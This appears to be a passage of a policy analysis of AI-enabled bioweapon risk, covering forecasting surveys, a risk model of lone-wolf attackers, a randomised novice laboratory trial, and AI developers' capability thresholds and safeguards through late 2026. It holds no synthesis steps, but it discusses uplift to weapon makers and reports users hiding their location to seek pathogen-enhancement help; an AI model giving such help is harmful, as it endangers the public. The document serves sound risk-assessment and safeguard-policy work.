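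Studies this small can easily miss a real effect. If 10 out of 50 people succeed with the internet alone and 18 out of 50 succeed with a model, the success rate nearly doubles, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. These results showed that early models did not help enormously, but they could not rule out a smaller benefit.

Peppin and colleagues' second objection, which has held up better, was that finding information is only an early step towards an attack. An attacker must still get materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the agent. They knew of no study that linked access to a language model with success in these later steps. They asked researchers to examine the whole chain, as an event tree does, and to give more attention to specialised biological software. They also said it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the danger, which they considered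 "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos and her co-authors argue from history in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*. They say more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded in making biological weapons if it were easy. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so weapon makers have needed long periods of trial and error, and skill has been a greater barrier than materials. They think AI in its current form is unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons "in the next few years". This forecast has a vague deadline and no probability, so it has some of the same faults as the warnings they criticise.

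Amodei replies that skill is what has changed. He expects a model to coach an ordinary person over weeks or months, as technical support staff help a customer fix a computer, rather than just supply a recipe. If that works, the failures of earlier programmes are weaker evidence about the future, because those programmes had no such coach. The history remains a good guide if laboratory skill comes mostly from practice that no conversation can replace. The AI Security Institute's findings fit either view so far, since answering questions better than experts is different from completing the work.

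He also says that sceptics keep retreating to weaker claims, first that models offered nothing beyond what Google could find, and then that they could not help with the whole process. He says models began to give clear help with some steps at the end of 2023, around the time that RAND and OpenAI were finding no significant uplift. His account and those findings could both be right, because a model may explain one difficult step well without making a complete plan much better.

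Newer measurements have undermined the claim that models add nothing to what is already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues limited that claim to the models of their time. Lentzos and her co-authors cited a British assessment from July 2023 that compared AI to an extremely junior analyst, a comparison that is now badly out of date. But their emphasis on the physical work is still justified, and Anthropic's figure measures uplift in several areas, not across the whole chain of steps needed to make a weapon.

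Another group of critics accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks companies are studying the wrong attacker. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain of too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They want more work on states, organised groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person. This matters for Amodei's argument, which relies heavily on the large number of unskilled individuals. An organised group has more patience and money than a loner, so the same model might help it more, but there are far fewer such groups.

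### Five suspicious cases

Until recently there was almost no public evidence about whether people with bad intentions were seeking AI help with biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous nine months in which users had asked Claude for help with biological work that could have weapons applications. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that these users hid their countries while asking for help to enhance pathogens or toxins.

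Five cases are more informative than a remark that someone might ask, but they are hard to interpret. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic did not claim that the users intended harm or that an attack was imminent. People may hide their location just to use a service unavailable where they live, and some legitimate research looks alarming to outsiders. But the company could count only the cases it noticed on its own models.

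McCallum said in October that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. Large biological attacks were already very rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence against his warning and equally weak evidence that safeguards are working. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, asks governments for "clear triggers for action" before a crisis. To set one, officials would have to decide beforehand whether five such cases would justify new rules or whether it would take fifty.

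## Numerical estimates of AI-enabled biological risk

To choose a trigger in advance, officials need some idea of how much a new AI ability adds to the danger. Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate this by surveying forecasters, modelling an attacker's chance of success at each step, and watching novices work in a real laboratory.

### The 2025 survey

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records about the year 2028. The median expert estimated a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. The generalists gave similar answers. One of the abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory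 experiments.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The median forecast did not rise to 1.5 percent a year after o3 passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey the institute ran later in 2025, which asked 77 people about a nearly identical outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3 percent. This was a different group, and some of them may have counted on safeguards that companies had since added. They may also have decided that the test meant less than people had supposed, which would be reasonable given how early a model passed it. Another possible explanation, less flattering to the forecasters, is that people find an ability less alarming once it arrives. The medians do not show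 which explanation is right.

Individual estimates also varied widely. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005 percent or less (one such outbreak in 20,000 years), and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more (one in a century). The experts in Lugar's survey had disagreed about as widely twenty years earlier.

In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also kept model weights private and protected the models against prompts designed to bypass their restrictions, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk and save at least 850 lives a year on average,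 worth about $6 billion at $7 million a life. However, the same experts estimated both the risk and the effect of the safeguards, and nobody has tested either estimate.

### Six numbers multiplied together

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, breaks its estimate into six inputs. A reader can dispute each input separately, which is not possible with a survey median because it does not show how the number was reached. The model covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation, and it counts an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths. It excludes anthrax, and it also excludes accidents, which the Forecasting Research Institute includes.

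The table gives Righetti's central values for the first four inputs. Where a cell has two numbers, the second assumes that AI has become good at coaching laboratory work and planning attacks, and that nobody has added safeguards. The last row is the product of the four inputs above it.

| Input | People with a PhD in laboratory biology | People with a science or engineering degree | Everyone else |
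|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6, then 12 | 1.6, then 34 | 0.5, then 10 |

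The estimate of the number of people is the best supported by evidence. Righetti started from American degree statistics, estimated how many graduates had enough money, and scaled the result up to a global figure. The 90 percent interval for PhDs is 40,000 to 400,000.

Ability is more disputed. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought most novices could succeed with online resources, while others thought even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their own specialty. The intervals for success are 5 to 50 percent for PhDs and 0.1 to 4 percent for science graduates. These figures are low partly because many people would give up. Righetti estimates that of those willing to spend a month on the project, about a third would last three months and 8 percent a year, and checks this against studies of diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. An AI coach would therefore need to help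 people succeed quickly to change the total much.

The third input covers everything outside the laboratory, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police. Righetti compares it with plots against American presidents, large robberies and past attempts to acquire unconventional weapons. The interval for science graduates is 10 to 70 percent. The report's summary tables label this row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses the figures as success rates.

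The fourth input, the rate of attempts, has the weakest evidence. Righetti found about two cases in thirty years in which people with science degrees might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Public records probably miss some plots. They imply about one ricin case every three years in the United States, yet some specialists felt sure the true number was more than ten a year. The interval for PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people per year.

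The last row adds up to about 8 attacks per 1,000 years without AI help and 57 with it. Righetti assumes that 20 percent of attacks (interval 10 to 40 percent) would become epidemics. This gives a yearly risk of an epidemic of about 0.16 percent without AI and 1.1 percent with it, close to the published results of 0.15 percent (0.02 to 1.4) and 1.05 percent (0.15 to 12.75). For the last input, deaths per epidemic, Righetti uses 2.5 million (100,000 to 10 million), based on natural pandemics.

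### Who the new attackers would be

In Righetti's simulations, AI help increases the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows only sevenfold because the newly capable people are less likely to want to attack. Biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of today's risk, but with AI help, science graduates account for 60 percent of the larger total.

This last assumption is the opposite of Amodei's, that newcomers would be more dangerous on average than trained scientists. Righetti assumes that a PhD biologist is ten times as likely to try as an equally capable science graduate, and still five times as likely once AI is available, because experts are more aware of the option and more confident of succeeding. The Justice Department's conclusion that an army scientist sent the anthrax letters supports Righetti, but it is only one case. If everyone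 in the table had the PhDs' rate of 0.3 per million, the yearly risk with AI would be nearly 7 percent instead of 1.1 percent, and today's risk would be about 0.7 percent. Amodei's assumption would raise the risk further. The disagreement about motive, which no biology test can settle, therefore changes the model's estimate about as much as AI does.

### Why the product is not 2,000

Righetti reports 2,000 deaths a year, although multiplying a 0.15 percent risk by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The figures differ because 2,000 is the median of 100,000 simulations rather than the product of the six inputs' central values. Each simulation drew a value for every input from its range and multiplied those values.

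If the yearly risk were exactly 0.15 percent, and an epidemic were equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the expected toll would be 150, 1,500 or 15,000 deaths a year. The median is 1,500, but the largest outcome raises the average to 5,550. Righetti's 2.5 million is close to the average of a skewed range whose middle value is about 1 million, so it is too high for estimating a median.

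Calculating expected value for policy requires the average number of deaths rather than the median. Righetti's median estimate rises from 2,000 deaths a year (146 to 35,000) without AI help to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) with it. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, a common skewed shape that Righetti assumes for several inputs, the averages are about four times higher, around 8,000 and 58,000. Righetti calls the medians "expected deaths" and values the increase of 12,000 at about $100 billion a year. A reader who took "expected deaths" to mean the average would underestimate the danger that the model implies.

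The rate of attempts and the size of the epidemic contribute most to the uncertainty because each ranges over a factor of a hundred. The effects of raising the inputs also compound. Raising only the science graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent leaves the estimated toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves it below 33,000, but raising both takes it above 100,000. If AI makes an attack easier, and more people attempt one because they hear it is easier, then estimating either effect alone will miss much of the increase in deaths.

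Some of the ranges are probably too narrow. In the 2025 survey, experts split into two camps over whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could start an epidemic. Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point and relied largely on private conversations, withholding some details for legitimate security reasons. But the range of 10 to 40 percent for the chance of an epidemic excludes the views of experts firmly in either camp.

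Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. Their medians were 0.1 percent a year without AI and 0.6 percent with it, or 2,000 and 8,000 deaths. They had read Righetti's draft and reasoning first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

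### Novices in a laboratory

Righetti's AI scenario assumes AI would enable an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested something similar in a randomised trial, with Righetti as one of the senior authors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stand in for making a dangerous virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

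Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far from statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they found, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent confidence interval for AI's effect runs from a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the upper end is about 17 percent, an increase of more than ten percentage points. The main result therefore does not exclude an effect as large as the one in Righetti's scenario, though that scenario involves a harder task.

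Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

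Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models helped them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. This is consistent with the argument by Lentzos and her co-authors that much laboratory skill comes from practice, since video may show such skill better than text can.

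The trial may overstate what a novice could do outside it, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate the help available to a determined attacker, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, could not work on the problem at home, and in 40 percent of cases never showed a model a picture of their work. The results are good evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not give most novices a virologist's skills. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

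### What forecasters learned from the trial

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of beginners would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were closest, with 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but virologists' knowledge of the laboratory work evidently did not help them predict how beginners would do.

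In the 2025 survey, experts expected AI to pass a virology test later than it did. Experts then overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. Both mistakes make sense if AI can do well on written questions without giving much practical help.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues count 26 forecasters who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised theirs, yet they write that most lowered their estimates slightly.

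A drop of only one-third could be reasonable even though the forecasters had been so wrong about the trial. In Righetti's model, most of today's risk comes from trained biologists, and a trial with novices reveals little about them. The forecasters also said how they would respond to more alarming results. Their median estimate for the outbreak would be 0.7 percent if 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded.

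The median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 6 to 7.5 percent. In a group of 77 people, that range spans about one person. Forecasters seem to have raised the 2025 result slightly, which is risky because experts had recently misjudged the pace of AI by five years or more.

### Before and after

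The best-known earlier exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent months trying to persuade each other about possible catastrophes. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups thought biological risks were less likely to cause a catastrophe or human extinction than AI or nuclear weapons. The organisers kept some questions about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared discussing them could spread dangerous ideas. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is mainly useful as a record of opinion before chatbots became part of the debate.

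More recent estimates cover different events. In late 2025, the crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7 percent chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. That is almost 2 percent a year, but the question also includes outbreaks among animals and plants.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe of any kind that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance of this by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly, rising to 2 and 10 percent by 2100. For smaller disasters, the same experts most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These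 results don't provide an estimate for biological attacks, so quoting the 10 percent figure as the risk of an AI-made plague would misuse it.

### Feelings dressed up as numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They recognise only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, which are counting similar past events, deducing it from a reliable theory, or relying on someone's judgment. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so the estimates rest on judgment, or in their words "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

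They add that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show that a forecaster is good at questions about rare events. They calculate that if an otherwise perfect forecaster never gave a probability below 1 percent, it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect the fault reliably with the Brier score.

A forecaster's low probabilities can be checked separately from their other forecasts. For example, someone might give a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If the 1 percent figure were right, about five of the events should have happened, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1 percent. It is harder to find 500 comparable questions. There have not been 500 opportunities for an AI-assisted epidemic, and accuracy about elections may not carry over to epidemics.

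The objection applies more to some inputs in estimates of biological risk than to others. Natural pandemics are a fair guide to how many people an epidemic might kill, degree statistics show how many biologists there are, and a trial can measure what novices can do. Estimates of these inputs have the kind of basis Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Estimates of the rate of attempts lack it, because two ambiguous cases in thirty years are hardly a statistical pattern and there is no theory of how many people would start a plague if they could. Kapoor also co-wrote a paper with Peppin and colleagues that called the existing studies of AI and biological risk often speculative, which is still true of work on the rate of attempts.

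Defenders of forecasting reply that explicit numbers can be corrected. People who had warned of "a serious risk" could have kept using the phrase after reading the Active Site results, while the forecasters had to decide whether 0.3 percent was still right. Righetti's model is even easier to correct, because anyone who thinks science graduates are as dangerous as PhDs can change one number and see the result. People who refuse to give a probability still have to judge the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, oppose restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

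The reply holds for the inputs but is weaker for the final figure, because years without an epidemic can hardly correct an estimate this low. Forecasters may also agree for bad reasons. After they saw the trial results and one another's answers, their estimates of the outbreak risk fell within a much narrower range, which Parry and colleagues describe as greater consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that published medians would serve as anchors and that estimates might converge without any new evidence. These forecasters did have new evidence, but they received it together with everyone else's answers, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The sources are also not independent of one another, since Righetti co-authored the 2025 survey, used it in the model, and then helped to run the trial.

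Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as how AI changes the way people work. The prediction about the trial was such a forecast, and it proved wrong within months. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates, which is possible only if someone has stated one.

### Deciding with a hundredfold range

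Righetti estimates the extra harm from AI in the laboratory-coach scenario at $100 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented half of this harm would be worth between $5 billion and $500 billion a year. It would therefore be worth buying for $1 billion but not for $1 trillion, wherever in the range the true harm falls. Righetti similarly concludes that the danger justifies specific safeguards but not an overreaction, and compares these safeguards to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

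Between those prices, the range does not determine whether the safeguard is worth buying. If the safeguard costs $100 billion a year, it seems not to be worth buying, because half of the central estimate is only $50 billion. But if the range is lognormal, the average harm is about $270 billion, and half of that is $135 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. The extra value comes from the top of the range, where the evidence is weakest.

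These figures assume that AI has already reached the level in the scenario, but the Active Site trial found no sign that the models of mid-2025 had. If a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its newest model has reached that level, every figure falls by a factor of ten. The $1 billion safeguard is then worth $5 billion at the central estimate, but only $500 million at the bottom of the range, which is less than it costs. It would also prevent less than half of the harm if attackers could switch to another company's unprotected model.

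A better trial would help determine whether a model has reached that level, but it would do less to narrow the overall range. Even if researchers knew exactly how many science graduates could make a virus with AI's help, they would still have to guess how many would want to, and Righetti's range for that spans a factor of a hundred.

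## If-then commitments triggered by what a model can do

The largest AI developers test what their models can do and promise to add safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. They can follow this rule without guessing how many people want to start an epidemic. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls such promises *if-then commitments*: if a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay the model's release if necessary until they are ready.

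Each commitment needs a capability threshold, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a list of safeguards required once it does. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon, the company will release it only with filters that block such help. The rule does not depend on how likely any graduate is to try.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an earlier paper by Karnofsky, points out that people can adopt such a rule without agreeing on whether major AI risks are imminent. Suppose one expert sees a 90 percent chance that a model will reach the threshold next year and another sees a 5 percent chance. Both can support the same commitment, because it imposes little burden until a model reaches the threshold.

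Two experts may still disagree about what would happen once a model had the ability. If each life is valued at $7 million, a safeguard that prevents half of the added deaths is worth $3.5 billion a year to an expert who thinks the ability would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, but $3.5 million to one who thinks it would add one. A conditional promise avoids the need to agree on when a capability will arrive, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Amodei and Righetti about who would misuse it.

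### Where probability comes back

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, contrasts capability thresholds with *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood or severity of an outcome. A risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Nobody can measure that increase directly, but a company can readily give a model a virology exam.

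But someone has to decide which abilities need a threshold. The Forum defines these as abilities that may pose "unacceptable levels of risk" without safeguards, and it is hard to call a risk unacceptable without some idea of how often people would use the ability to cause harm. Righetti's estimates of expected deaths are one way to justify the choice openly.

A company must also decide how accurate its test has to be. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its new model has crossed the threshold. The test flags 90 percent of models that have crossed it and 20 percent of those that have not. If the test does not flag the new model, the chance that it has crossed the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

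Whether 5 percent counts as "ruled out" depends on how much the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. If they cost $100 million a year and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm from a model that had crossed the threshold, they are worth adding if the probability is above 2 percent, so the company should add them despite the negative result. If they cost $500 million, the break-even probability is 10 percent and the company can leave them out. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is therefore relying on some probability, even if it never states one.

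Because no filter blocks every attempt and no security team can keep out every spy, a company also has to choose which attackers its safeguards should be strong enough to stop.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until May 2025, it released every model under protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. The next level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

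Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could stay at the lower level only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The burden of proof therefore fell on anyone who wanted fewer safeguards, much as it does under a strong precautionary principle. Anthropic had met that burden for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but warned that its next models might need more safeguards.

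When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required ASL-3, but applied ASL-3 anyway. *System card*, a summary of the weapons tests, lists trials of how much the model helped people, expert attempts to get dangerous answers from it, and questions on virology. According to the summary, Anthropic could not rule out the level of uplift that ASL-3 was meant for. The commitment had begun as a promise to act if a model had a given capability, but in practice it required action unless Anthropic could show that the model lacked that capability.

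The new safeguards used separate AI systems to read users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic aimed to stop extended help with a whole weapons project, not to hide individual facts that anyone can look up. It also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If a model took up two terabytes and a thief could send out only ten gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, copying it would take 200 days.

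Anthropic designed these controls mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. Someone judging the threat by its worst conceivable outcome would have had no reason to leave out hostile governments, which could do more harm with a stolen model. Anthropic accepted some risks to keep the safeguards affordable, as one would expect from a company weighing likelihood and cost.

### ChatGPT agent and Google's thresholds

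Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can use a web browser and run programs. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, again without proof that it had reached that level. The level is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The phrase "cannot rule out" has since spread beyond biology. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, after rating earlier models one level lower.

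Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its analysts identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each. The method resembles an event tree without the probabilities, though likelihood still plays a small part. The biological level in the September 2025 version refers to additional *expected* harm on a severe scale, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the framework covers the fields where severe risk "may be most likely to arise". Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the biological level. The April 2026 revision, described in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, still relies on capability levels.

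### The cards of late 2026

Anthropic now has two chemical and biological thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached it. CB-2 covers help with new weapons. In the spring 2026 version quoted in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help a team, such as one with expert backing and moderate resources, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19.

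Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for organisations Anthropic has vetted. The table gives the company's judgments since June 2026.

| Model | Date | Has it reached CB-2? | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | No, but "a much less clear judgment" than before | Expanded, on Fable |
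| Opus 5 | Between June and September | No | ASL-3, as for the older Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, with some uncertainty | Expanded, on Fable |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | No | Expanded, as for Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | No | Strong, on Fable |

In *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It therefore strengthened the safeguards, although it thought the model was below the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 likewise reports that the model is below CB-2 but has the expanded protections. Anthropic thus tightens safeguards as a model approaches CB-2, before it reaches the threshold.

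Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific projects, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

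If the teams had 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them about seven times faster. That figure comes from graders' estimates rather than a comparison group, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the novices' changing opinions in the Active Site trial suggest. The low feasibility scores are better evidence on CB-2, because fast work on a plan that would fail doesn't produce a weapon.

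OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, High in biology and chemistry but Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in biology if it can help experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation, found mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biological capability.

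### From thresholds towards risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, describes the original policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". According to Anthropic, the new version adds regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a main chapter covers the Risk Reports, and the safety levels that governed the Opus 4 decision have moved to an appendix.

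This moves towards estimating risk, but only partly. Anthropic still tests models against CB-1 and CB-2, and revised its threshold for new weapons in May. It also states many of its conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. It called the catastrophic risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", and in June it corrected a summary of the risk from misaligned AI from "low" to "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Unless a company says what range each phrase covers, readers cannot tell whether such a change means the risk is half as large or a hundredth as large.

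### "Cannot rule out" and the one percent doctrine

Anthropic and OpenAI treated an unproven capability as if it were established, which only partly resembles Cheney's view that the government should act on a 1 percent chance as if it were a certainty. The companies treated an ability as certain, not an attack, and they released both models.

The harm done by acting on a false alarm also differs greatly. A company that adds an unnecessary filter pays for some extra computing and frustrates some users, but it can remove the filter later. If a government invades a country on a false suspicion, the deaths are irreversible. Even a small chance that a model has crossed the threshold can therefore justify the filter, just as a small chance of disease can justify a vaccine.

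Cheney said the response was not about analysis, whereas the companies' frameworks require them to test a model. The results have affected which safety level a model gets. Sonnet 3.7 stayed at ASL-2. In October 2025 Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at the same level after finding that it posed only limited risks of this kind, although the company had already applied ASL-3 to larger models.

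In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. If biology tests also can't give a convincing negative, "cannot rule out" will be true of every strong model, and a company that always acts on it will be reasoning from possibility alone.

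To check whether a decision depends on the probability, one can ask whether it would change if the probability were a hundred times lower. In the invented example, after the negative test, there was still a 5 percent chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and the $100 million safeguards were worth adding if that chance was above 2 percent. At 0.05 percent, they would not be. A company that would still add them should explain why. It may have a good reason, such as needing practice at running them before a more capable model arrives. Anthropic gave this reason for acting early with Opus 4.

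### Has a negative result ever removed a safeguard?

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. The clearest relaxation since then came in August 2026, for a different reason. When Fable 5's filters flag a user's biology question as risky, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had reduced these switches by about 85 percent, because the filters had been catching too many harmless questions about things like symptoms and lab results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that Anthropic kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

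Anthropic had learned that its filters were imprecise, but had not concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared. Evidence of a safeguard's drawbacks has therefore led the company to narrow it, and negative test results have kept some models from getting stricter safeguards in the first place. In neither case did the company lift a safeguard because a test had shown that the model did not need it.

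Opus 5 comes closer. Anthropic gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5's expanded ones, because it judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. This reason is puzzling, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic had thought Fable 5 needed the expanded protections. Anthropic then gave those protections to the more capable Opus 5.5.

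The Active Site trial did not rule out a substantial benefit from AI, and by the time its results appeared in 2026 the companies had newer models, so it gave them little reason to lift safeguards. A good trial takes months to run and analyse, so evidence that a model is harmless will probably keep arriving after the company has replaced it, and safeguards will accumulate. Companies could limit this by stating beforehand what result would lead them to remove a safeguard, or by making each safeguard expire unless they renew it.

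### Vague thresholds and worn-out tests

Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these system cards, agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not trigger CB-2. But he complains that the judgment is "a function of vibes" and says Anthropic should state what score would have done so. Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" leave a company free to decide after seeing the results, when it has a product ready to sell. A published cutoff would reduce that freedom, but a precise cutoff on a poor test could be worse than careful judgment, because a model might answer every question correctly and still be little help in a laboratory. Anthropic could publish the feasibility score that would make it reconsider, without making the decision automatic.

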